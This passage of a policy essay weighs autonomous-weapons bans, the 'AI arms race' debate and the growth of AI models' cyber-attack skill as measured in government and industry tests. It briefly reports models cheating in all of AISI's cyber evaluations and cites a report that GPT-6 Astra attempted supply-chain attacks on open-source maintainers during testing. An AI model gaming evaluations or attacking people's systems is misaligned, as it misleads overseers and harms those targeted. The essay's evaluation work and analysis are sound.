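The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, now before the courts, shows that limits set in a company's terms of sale are a weak safeguard when a powerful customer objects and can turn to other suppliers. Amodei proposes putting the limits in law. He says he would support civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

He could make a stronger case for his domestic limits. A ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens doesn't weaken its army against a foreign enemy, so the usual argument from military necessity doesn't apply. Limits on use abroad do weaken the army, and he leaves those vague.

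A harder problem is that weapons can outlast the government that bought them. Amodei concedes that some democracies are already losing the safeguards that stop their armed forces from turning against their own people. If a later government took control of the courts, it would also control the off switch. He can reply that such a government could buy or build the weapons itself, so earlier restraint would not have saved anyone. That is partly true, but building an army of drones takes time, and until it is finished the government still needs soldiers, who may refuse orders. Horowitz observes that robotic forces could appeal to autocrats because they often distrust their own troops. This is an argument against replacing soldiers in large numbers, even in a democracy, but a much weaker one against software that helps soldiers find a radar.

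In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), Jordan Ryan argues that a closed group cannot inspect the places where much of the danger lies, and that outsiders will not feel bound by rules they did not help write. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system included rivals from the start. This criticism applies less to the scholars' version because an incidents agreement is useful mainly between rivals.

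Ryan also acknowledges the best objection to his own argument, that inspection may not work. In 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons. Ryan concludes that states should start designing verification for AI early. Amodei is probably right that nobody can yet enforce a halt to AI development, but an agreement about weapons could require much less. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls a total ban on military AI unworkable but argues that states could prohibit particular uses if they defined them clearly and could check compliance. Democracies could arm themselves and still negotiate such bans.

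## The case for prohibition and refusal

Amodei would allow fully autonomous weapons if courts, legislatures and commanders could keep them in check. Supporters of prohibition think some of these weapons are unacceptable however well a government supervises them. But the treaty they propose would leave many autonomous weapons legal and would not cover most other military AI.

### What the treaty would ban

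The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulates the rest. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would allow others, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but limit their targets, area of operation and running time. Armed forces could use them only where no civilians are present, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

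Most armed forces already work roughly within these limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and almost always with an operator watching. The treaty would therefore take away few of the weapons they rely on today. It would mainly stop them from loosening the limits, which the ICRC says is starting to happen.

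Stop Killer Robots words the first ban differently in *Our policies*. The ban would cover weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control", for example because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate, or because they could switch to a new type of target without a person's approval. Its ban on targeting people would apply even when a person is in control, so a gun turret that fired at anyone who crossed a line would be illegal even if a guard could turn it off.

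Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the coalition, wants the same two bans. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it also calls for a general duty to keep meaningful human control over any use of force, to close loopholes, and for the treaty to cover police as well as soldiers. In January it complained that the draft rules under discussion at the CCW contained neither ban (*Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2026). But in September it urged states to adopt the draft anyway and said that a ban on targeting people could wait for negotiations (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

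António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has done more to set a deadline for a treaty than to design one. In 2023 he urged states to conclude a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026 (Creutz 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*). That October, he and the ICRC's president issued a joint appeal, quoted in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross".

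Pope Leo XIV goes further than the others. In his May 2026 encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, he insists that lethal decisions remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War*, 2026). The Holy See, which represents the Pope in diplomacy, wants an immediate moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. It also wants to ban any that could be expected to cause accidental casualties, according to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*. Such a ban would be stricter than the laws of war, which allow expected harm to civilians if it is not excessive.

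### Arguments that better technology would weaken

Much of the legal case rests on what machines cannot yet do. Under the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, the laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. The ICRC argues that people bear these duties and cannot hand them to a machine. But since an autonomous weapon picks its own target, whoever activates it must judge in advance every strike it might make, anywhere it operates and for as long as it is active.

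This is feasible for an enemy radar, which remains a military target all day. It is much harder for people, whose legal protection can change within seconds. Nobody may attack a wounded or surrendering soldier, but to a sensor, laying down a rifle may look much like raising it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC also gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief is a lawful target while helping the enemy, but not if the motive is personal gain.

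Better technology would answer much of this. Human Rights Watch thinks it implausible that machines could ever make such judgements, which is a risky forecast on which to base a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty, concedes in its *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) that more sophisticated weapons may help armies comply with the law, though perhaps after a long period of unlawful attacks.

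Some of the legal argument would remain even if the weapons were accurate. Deciding how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge would justify is a value judgement, and the bridge may lose its military importance after someone has launched the weapon. An accurate system may also be unpredictable. The ICRC would still object to a system that picked the right target almost every time if no one could explain how it did so.

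One argument for prohibition is that autonomous weapons may leave nobody to hold accountable for the harm they cause. Human Rights Watch expects courts to have trouble convicting an operator for the unpredictable act of a machine the operator could not understand. Victims who tried to sue the programmers would also face legal obstacles.

Law could close much of this gap without a ban. A state could make commanders answer for everything hit by a weapon they activate. The Holy See wants the people who design, train, authorise and use these systems to be responsible for them, and wants records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. Reliability would also help, because a commander who sends a predictable weapon into a crowded market cannot claim that the result was unexpected. But it might make rare accidents harder to punish, since relying on a weapon that almost never fails is not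 reckless.

### Arguments that better technology would not weaken

Human Rights Watch argues that even a weapon that made no errors would violate human dignity, because whoever takes a life should understand what that life is worth, and a machine cannot. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. The Holy See told the CCW conference in November 2026 that obeying the laws of war is necessary but not enough, because compliance does not settle whether anyone may delegate killing at all. Its paper argued that machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgement involves conscience (Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*).

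Ordinary weapons often fail the same test. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it or weigh each life. Supporters of a ban can reply that the gunner at least chose that trench at that moment, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses only a type of target. This difference is real, but it may not justify an absolute ban, because civilians near the front have good reason to prefer a machine if it would kill fewer of them than soldiers would.

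The argument also does not apply to a weapon that attacks only missiles or empty vehicles, so it supports little beyond the ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch adds that most soldiers feel a strong resistance to killing, which machines lack. This is a claim about outcomes, and machines' lack of emotion could also improve those outcomes, since the organisation grants that machines would not act out of fear or anger.

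The danger of autonomous weapons spreading grows as the weapons improve. Before the November talks, the UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could acquire them, Anews reports. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes a swarm that could kill everyone wearing a red sweater, carrying a poster or speaking a certain language. Better sensors would make such a swarm more useful for persecution and, the Future of Life Institute warns, for genocide. Human Rights Watch expects that a repressive government would frighten people out of protesting by owning such weapons, so it might not have to use them.

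This argument is more convincing as a warning than as a case for a treaty, because armed groups do not sign treaties and many drone parts are sold openly. A ban could still keep finished weapons out of state arsenals, where armed groups might otherwise buy or steal them. It would do less about repressive governments, which could refuse to join.

The Holy See also fears that autonomous weapons will make wars more likely. Its representative, Daniel Pacho, told a disarmament conference in February that when such weapons become the combatants, the burden of responsibility disappears and the threshold for conflict falls (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development*, 2026). Reliable weapons would make war more likely still, because a government that risks few of its own soldiers has less reason to avoid it.

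### A treaty without the great powers

The November talks ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, had already urged willing states to go ahead without the others. One route is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties, 65 or more, call a negotiating conference open to all states. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate from the existing draft. That would be just enough if they all backed a conference, but some may be unwilling to bypass Russia and the United States.

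Diplomats have long objected that a ban does little if its signatories do not make the weapons, as Anews reported in *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Supporters reply that a treaty can stigmatize a weapon, and that the stigma then affects states that never signed. For example, the United States did not ratify the landmine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU.

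A treaty that banned production could also put pressure on suppliers and finance. Companies in member states could not make the weapons, and banks and pension funds would know clearly which business to avoid. This would probably work less well than it did for landmines, because the chips in drones also have civilian uses.

Stigma is more promising, at least for weapons that target people. The public can easily understand a ban on them, and a government would have trouble denying that it owned one. "Unpredictable" weapons are harder to stigmatize because every army will say that its own are predictable.

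Supporters of prohibition also think delay helps weapons developers. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in 2022 that the longer talks stall, the more time developers have to make the weapons commercially viable (Common Dreams, 2022).

### Refusing to take part

Engineers, researchers and companies can refuse to work on weapons without waiting for a treaty. Pope Leo gives them some support in his encyclical, where he asks for clear responsibility at every stage, beginning with the people who design the systems. But refusing to take part in building a weapon is a different aim from stopping it.

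An engineer who believes it is wrong to build machines that kill people has a reason to refuse even if, as Karp claims, someone else will build them anyway. It is harder to decide which work to refuse. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, warned that armed forces would inevitably adapt civilian advances, as Kritski and Almeida (2026) recount in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*. If so, a researcher who turns down a defence contract but goes on improving image recognition still contributes to weapons. The researcher can reply that foreseeing a military use is different from designing for it, but that difference only reduces their responsibility.

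The effect of a refusal depends largely on how easily the customer can replace whoever refuses. In 2018 more than 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that was setting up an AI weapons centre with the defence company Hanwha. According to *Frameworks / Treaties*, an online list of rules and initiatives, the dispute eased after KAIST's president said it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. The researchers had leverage because a university needs foreign colleagues, but they obtained only an assurance about one type of weapon. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven the same year achieved less because the Pentagon found another supplier.

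Refusal can even make things worse if careful people leave and careless ones replace them. That may be a decisive reason to stay for someone who wants to change the outcome, but someone who refuses on principle could weigh it and still leave.

### Countries facing invasion

Ukraine is the hardest case for supporters of a ban. A country with fewer soldiers than its invader needs weapons that require fewer operators and keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. If Ukraine joined a treaty and Russia stayed out, the treaty would bind Ukraine but not Russia.

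Landmines show how a military threat can strain a ban. Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty, but in 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky called American mines "very important" to halting Russian attacks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anti-mine treaty signatories slam US decision to send mines to Ukraine*. Several European countries have since withdrawn from the treaty over Russian threats, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

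The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons would permit much of what Ukraine uses. Ukraine could keep its lock-on drones, which fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and, within limits, its autonomous defences against missiles. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike, even when reconnaissance drones fly without an operator. USCCB's *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026) quotes a passage in which Pope Leo also preserves a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense".

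This answer is good for tanks and missiles but weaker for infantry. If soldiers attack on foot under heavy jamming, the defender may badly want a drone that can find them by itself, and the ban on targeting people would forbid it. The ICRC's rule about civilians would also keep autonomous weapons out of many towns near the front. Supporters have to accept that a defender could sometimes lose ground or lives because of a ban, as can happen under other laws of war, and argue that the protection is worth those losses.

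Ukraine appears to think a treaty could be compatible with its defence. RBC-Ukraine and LB.ua, both citing the Guardian, report that it was among the states that supported a new protocol at the November talks or were open to one. Neither quotes a Ukrainian official, and being open to a protocol is a weaker commitment than supporting it. The draft rules discussed that year also did not ban weapons that target people, so Ukraine could have accepted them and kept the drones it might most want to use against infantry.

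## The case that "arms race" is the wrong description

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks states are not in an AI arms race. Many people who want to ban AI weapons and many who want to build them believe that they are, including the ICRC, which warns against the race, and the Pentagon, which means to win it. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025, Scharre called the rivalry between the United States and China "a contest of adoption". In his view, the side that works out how to use AI well will gain more than the side that has it first. If he is right, states have much less reason to rush military AI, but the argument for building it still holds.

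### What the 1% counts

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre relies on the way scholars define an arms race and takes his test from Michael Wallace. Wallace wrote in 1979 that an arms race needs abnormally fast growth in the military spending of at least two rivals at once, caused by their competition rather than by domestic pressures. Military spending normally grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%. Examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

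Scharre thinks spending on AI is far too small to qualify as an arms race. He told 80,000 Hours that Bloomberg had searched the Pentagon's budget and put AI at about 1% of it, which he said was "not even a priority."

The figure probably comes from an estimate Scharre cited in 2021, in which Bloomberg Government found $5 billion for AI research and development in the fiscal year 2020 budget. That estimate leaves out the cost of buying and running systems that contain AI. Scharre says the Pentagon has no good figure of its own, and other estimates differ widely from this one.

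| US figure | Amount | Share of the total budget | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2020 | $5 billion | 0.7% | AI research and development |
| Request for 2024 | $1.8 billion | 0.2% | The Pentagon's AI request |
| Request for 2027 | $54.6 billion | 3.6% | One office for drones and other uncrewed systems |
| Request for 2027 | Over $74 billion | About 5% | All drone and counter-drone technology |

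The 1% is also a share of the budget, whereas Wallace's test is about growth. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI request for 2021 was roughly $800 million, so it grew by about 31% a year up to 2024. That doesn't meet the test, which applies to a country's whole military budget, but it shows that a military can build up AI rapidly while spending only a small share of its budget on it.

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027, which came out six months after the interview, is harder for Scharre to dismiss. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the request was for $1.5 trillion in total, 42% more than the year before. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office within the Pentagon, would get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million.

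Some of that jump probably reflects a change in accounting, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts" for the first time. ExecutiveGov reports that total drone and counter-drone spending would triple, which is a fairer comparison. Even that figure does not measure AI spending, because many drones are remotely piloted and use little AI.

Much of the money was also uncertain. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the total depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass budget measures without the usual Senate supermajority. So did most of the warfare group's funds, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The total would easily pass Wallace's threshold with the $350 billion, but would fall just under it otherwise, growing by about 9% before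 inflation. The test also has to be met by two countries, and an American budget doesn't show what China is spending or why.

### Adoption and the pace of organisations

Scharre expects the United States and China to have roughly the same AI, with their leading laboratories six to 12 months apart. He estimates that the US military is at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the frontier in adopting AI. A military that far behind gains almost nothing from a one-year lead in models. He compares AI to the tank and the aeroplane, where finding the best way to use them mattered more than having them first. He thinks it is unclear whether the American or the Chinese armed forces will be better at finding the best uses for AI.

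In March 2026 Scharre wrote for CNAS, the think tank where he is executive vice president, that the main obstacles are bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. He called it a fallacy to blame policies or worries about ethics.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar argument about society as a whole. They think AI will be transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want people to study such bottlenecks and work out which can safely be widened.

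The same reasoning fits much of what armed forces have done in peacetime. Project Maven, for example, took nine years to get stable funding. The reasoning fits less well in war, when commanders have urgent reasons to remove bottlenecks. Unlike a drug company, which cannot skip clinical trials to catch up with a competitor, an army under attack can send an untested drone to the front. Maven's users doubled in about eight months in 2026, during and after the war with Iran.

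Scharre's estimate of a five-to-ten-year lag may also be going out of date. If the Pentagon comes close to the January memo's target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of release, a six-month lead in models will start to matter. Scharre could answer that soldiers still have to learn how to use a model once it is installed, which is harder than installing it.

### How talk of a race could start one

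Scharre quotes Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". He adds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, unlike a missile or a tank. Countries can compete to adopt it across their economies without competing in weapons.

Other critics worry about the effects of the phrase itself. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the dangers of talking about a race as well as those of being in one, including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer, which quotes him, warns that the fiction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

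In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe the same loop that Karp's critics fear, in which each country's faster investment convinces the other that the race is real. They say that talk of a race in effect creates a security dilemma.

So far the evidence that this is happening with AI is mostly anecdotal. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which it opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

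The Cold War offers a clearer case of a build-up based on a mistake. In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pushed to catch up quickly. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four, according to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article warns against "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up that poorly matches the threat a state faces.

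Something similar may have happened on a small scale with AI. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The strategy is good evidence that China is not racing to build general intelligence, but much weaker evidence about its armed forces, which could be racing to build drones under a different plan.

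Arbel and Tokson also argue that nobody can win an AI race because it has no finish line and knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to acquire. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that a lead in AI models will last, but it does not show that there is no arms race, since the naval race between Britain and Germany had no finish line either.

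### What the doubters would do differently

If leads in AI are short and adoption is slow, a rival's supposed lead is a poor reason to skip tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The F-35 programme was also reckless, starting production before the fighter's first test flight, yet it still took 25 years to get from the initial idea to operational use.

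These cases weaken Horowitz's argument that armed forces will make AI safe because they want their weapons to work. Accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Scharre concludes that armed forces accept a good deal of risk to get a capability they value, and that competition could make them accept more.

He recommends spending more on testing AI under realistic conditions and on training the people who use it. He also wants states to be open about how they test. He argues that a government that pays for safety research gives its rivals better evidence of its intentions than one that only makes promises. He advises officials to stop claiming there is an arms race, since the claim could encourage other states to cut corners.

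Scharre fears that automated forces could escalate a conflict faster than leaders can follow, which makes crisis communication important. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can halt a war, so rival governments would have to agree on ways to pause before a crisis began. A hotline would help somewhat after two drones collided in the South China Sea, but much less in a battle that machines fought in seconds.

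Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. For an armed force, this could mean practising how to fight when its AI fails or an enemy corrupts it. Such preparation is useful whether or not the enemy is ahead.

None of this advice requires a country to refuse military AI. Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having. People who believe there is a race can also accept the advice. Peter Quaranto, a policy fellow at the University of Notre Dame who writes for its Kroc Institute, believes the United States and China are racing but still recommends voluntary safeguards that each could adopt alone or by agreement with the other.

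### Reasons to keep the phrase

Military budgets are a poor measure of military AI. Copying an existing model to another unit costs very little, so an army could become much more capable without spending much more. Companies also pay most of the cost of developing the models that armed forces now use. Scharre answers that counting private investment would make "arms race" even less accurate, because most of that money does not go into weapons. His argument was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, when a single commercial model can both write office software and find ways into an enemy's network.

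CEPA's *AI and arms races* observes that people can support almost any story about an AI race by choosing their statistics, because there is little agreement on which ones matter. This is a problem for Scharre's 1% figure as well as for the people he criticises.

Some well-informed observers still see a race. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one between companies and one between superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits.

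Scharre himself warns of an "arms race in speed". Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make decisions faster, even if the decisions were worse. Each side might hand more control to machines just to keep up, even without a large rise in spending. If an arms race is any build-up in which each rival arms faster because the other does, this would be one, and Scharre's disagreement with people who use the phrase is partly about how to define it.

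The doubters argue that talk of an arms race can start one. If they are right, years of such talk may already have done so. Scharre's statement that "There is no arms race" could have been true when he wrote it in 2021 and false by the time the Pentagon made "Military AI Dominance" its goal.

### What would decide between the views

Scharre would be wrong by his own test if American and Chinese military spending both grew by more than 10% a year for several years and each country's plans showed it was responding to the other. Growth alone would not be enough, because two states can modernise at the same time for separate reasons.

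Cases in which a threat turned out to be smaller than expected would be especially informative. Suppose the United States learned that a Chinese programme was years behind. If it then slowed its own programme, that would suggest that the rivalry had been driving American work. If it carried on, the likelier causes would be domestic, such as suppliers, military careers and votes in Congress, and Wallace would not call the result an arms race.

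Researchers could test the claim about adoption by comparing units or armies that use older and newer AI. Scharre's advice would be sound if well-trained soldiers with last year's model regularly did better than poorly trained ones with the latest, but the case for hurrying would be stronger if the soldiers with the newest model usually won.

The claim that talk of an arms race is self-fulfilling is harder to test because the best evidence would be in Chinese planning documents, which are mostly secret. To confirm it, researchers would need to find that Chinese planners had raised budgets or shortened tests because of what American officials said. Congress could look for American evidence by asking the Pentagon which tests it has waived since January 2026 and whether it gave China's progress as the reason.

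## Cyber attack skill as a by-product of general progress

Military budgets, which Scharre uses to argue that there is no arms race, leave out capabilities that armed forces never paid for. The clearest example is skill at breaking into computers. AI companies have built general-purpose models that can attack a network on their own, and Anthropic says it did not set out to teach its model to do this. Cyber attack therefore seems the area where offensive capability is most likely to rise regardless of what governments intend.

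### Finding flaws and exploiting them

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes two skills needed to break into a computer through its software. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in a program, such as a place where it accepts more data than it has room for and the excess spills into other parts of memory. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into something an intruder can use. Triggering a flaw may only crash the program, while a good exploit controls the failure precisely enough to make the program run the intruder's commands. To take over a whole network, an attacker must also link dozens of steps across many machines.

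A programmer who repairs a flaw does much of the same work as an attacker. They find the faulty code, work out which input triggers the flaw, and check that the input does no harm after the repair. Skill at exploiting flaws also helps defenders. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, raised fewer false alarms than earlier models partly because it could test a suspected flaw by exploiting it. Making a model unable to attack software would therefore probably make it worse at protecting software.

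Some dangerous skills may be easier to separate from useful ones than cyber attack skills are. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, though AISI warned that further training might undo it. There seems to be no comparable data that a developer could filter out for a model that has to debug code.

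### Where the skill came from

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team (2026) stated in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities. The team described them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and said the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

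Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic keeps most details of its training secret. The company also has a reason to prefer this account, since it would attract more blame for building a hacking tool on purpose. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in cyber attack skill that spring, and general-purpose models from Chinese companies followed a few months behind.

The pace of improvement is some further evidence that cyber skill is a by-product of general progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software engineering in general, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the evaluation group METR's data. If companies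 had been putting special effort into hacking, cyber skill would probably have grown faster than general programming skill.

Mythos Preview fits this pattern less well. It far exceeded the cyber trend, but including it shortens the doubling time for software only from 4.2 months to 4. One possible reason is that Anthropic gave it more security training than the statement suggests. Another is that long attacks depend heavily on reliability. If an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 19% of its attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time will finish 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, which weakens the effect, but a modest general improvement can still produce a sudden jump in attack skill.

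Even if Anthropic's account is right, the skill is no longer a surprise. Developers now know that the next round of general training will probably produce a model that is better at cyber attacks, and they have continued training.

### What the tests of Mythos measured

AISI first tested Mythos Preview on short exercises in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. It solved 73% of the expert-level ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

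The harder test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly faced the industrial ones.

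By May AISI had a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A rule that required testing only when a company announced a new model would have missed this improvement.

Both networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the networks. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one. In July AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may reflect shortcuts more than skill. However, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing per attempt.

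The evidence on exploit development is stronger. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 already repaired flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Testers gave each model the flawed version and the repair, which shows where the flaw was. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on 21 of the 41. No other model did so under the same conditions. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the tests of its own models, but the academics who built the benchmark verified the results. For one exploit, Mythos Preview carried out a plan similar to one that one of these academics and another specialist had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

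Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Even if Mythos Preview was only three months ahead, defenders had less time to prepare than they would have expected from the trend.

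It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at discovering flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The increase coincided with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations the model and up to $100 million in credits to run it. With so much more money going into the search, older models might also have found many more flaws.

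The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But those tools may have left little to find, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform on neglected software. AISLE, a security startup, said even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw that someone has already found may be much easier than finding it.

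Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite security researcher at discovering vulnerabilities, but that earlier models were already very good at it. This makes it less plausible that a policy could have contained this half of the skill, which had probably spread to models on general sale before Anthropic restricted one.

### The strongest models by December 2026

AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, responded with harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not build in a route to the target. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected no public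 model to solve it in 2026.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, which is only slightly older, needed nearly 43 hours and $429. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

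The models succeeded by forming hypotheses, testing them, and adapting when they met unfamiliar problems, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This fits Anthropic's explanation of where the skill comes from. Good researchers in any field work this way, so a company that wants AI to do science will train these habits deliberately, whether or not it cares about hacking.

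Zero Energy still lacked many of a real organisation's protections. The network was smaller than a real company's, one of the protections for stored passwords was off, and nobody was watching for intruders. A setup error also let the models reach more internal systems than AISI had intended, though without passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or "evade a capable security operations team". But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

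The security firm Irregular found a similar gap in its own tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

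OpenAI nevertheless puts both Astra models in the "Critical" category of its own safety framework. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hardened systems without help. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". The result on evasion matters more to an armed force, because a spy who wants to stay in an enemy network for months needs to go unnoticed. General progress seems to be improving some parts of attack skill faster than others.

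### What restricting the models achieved

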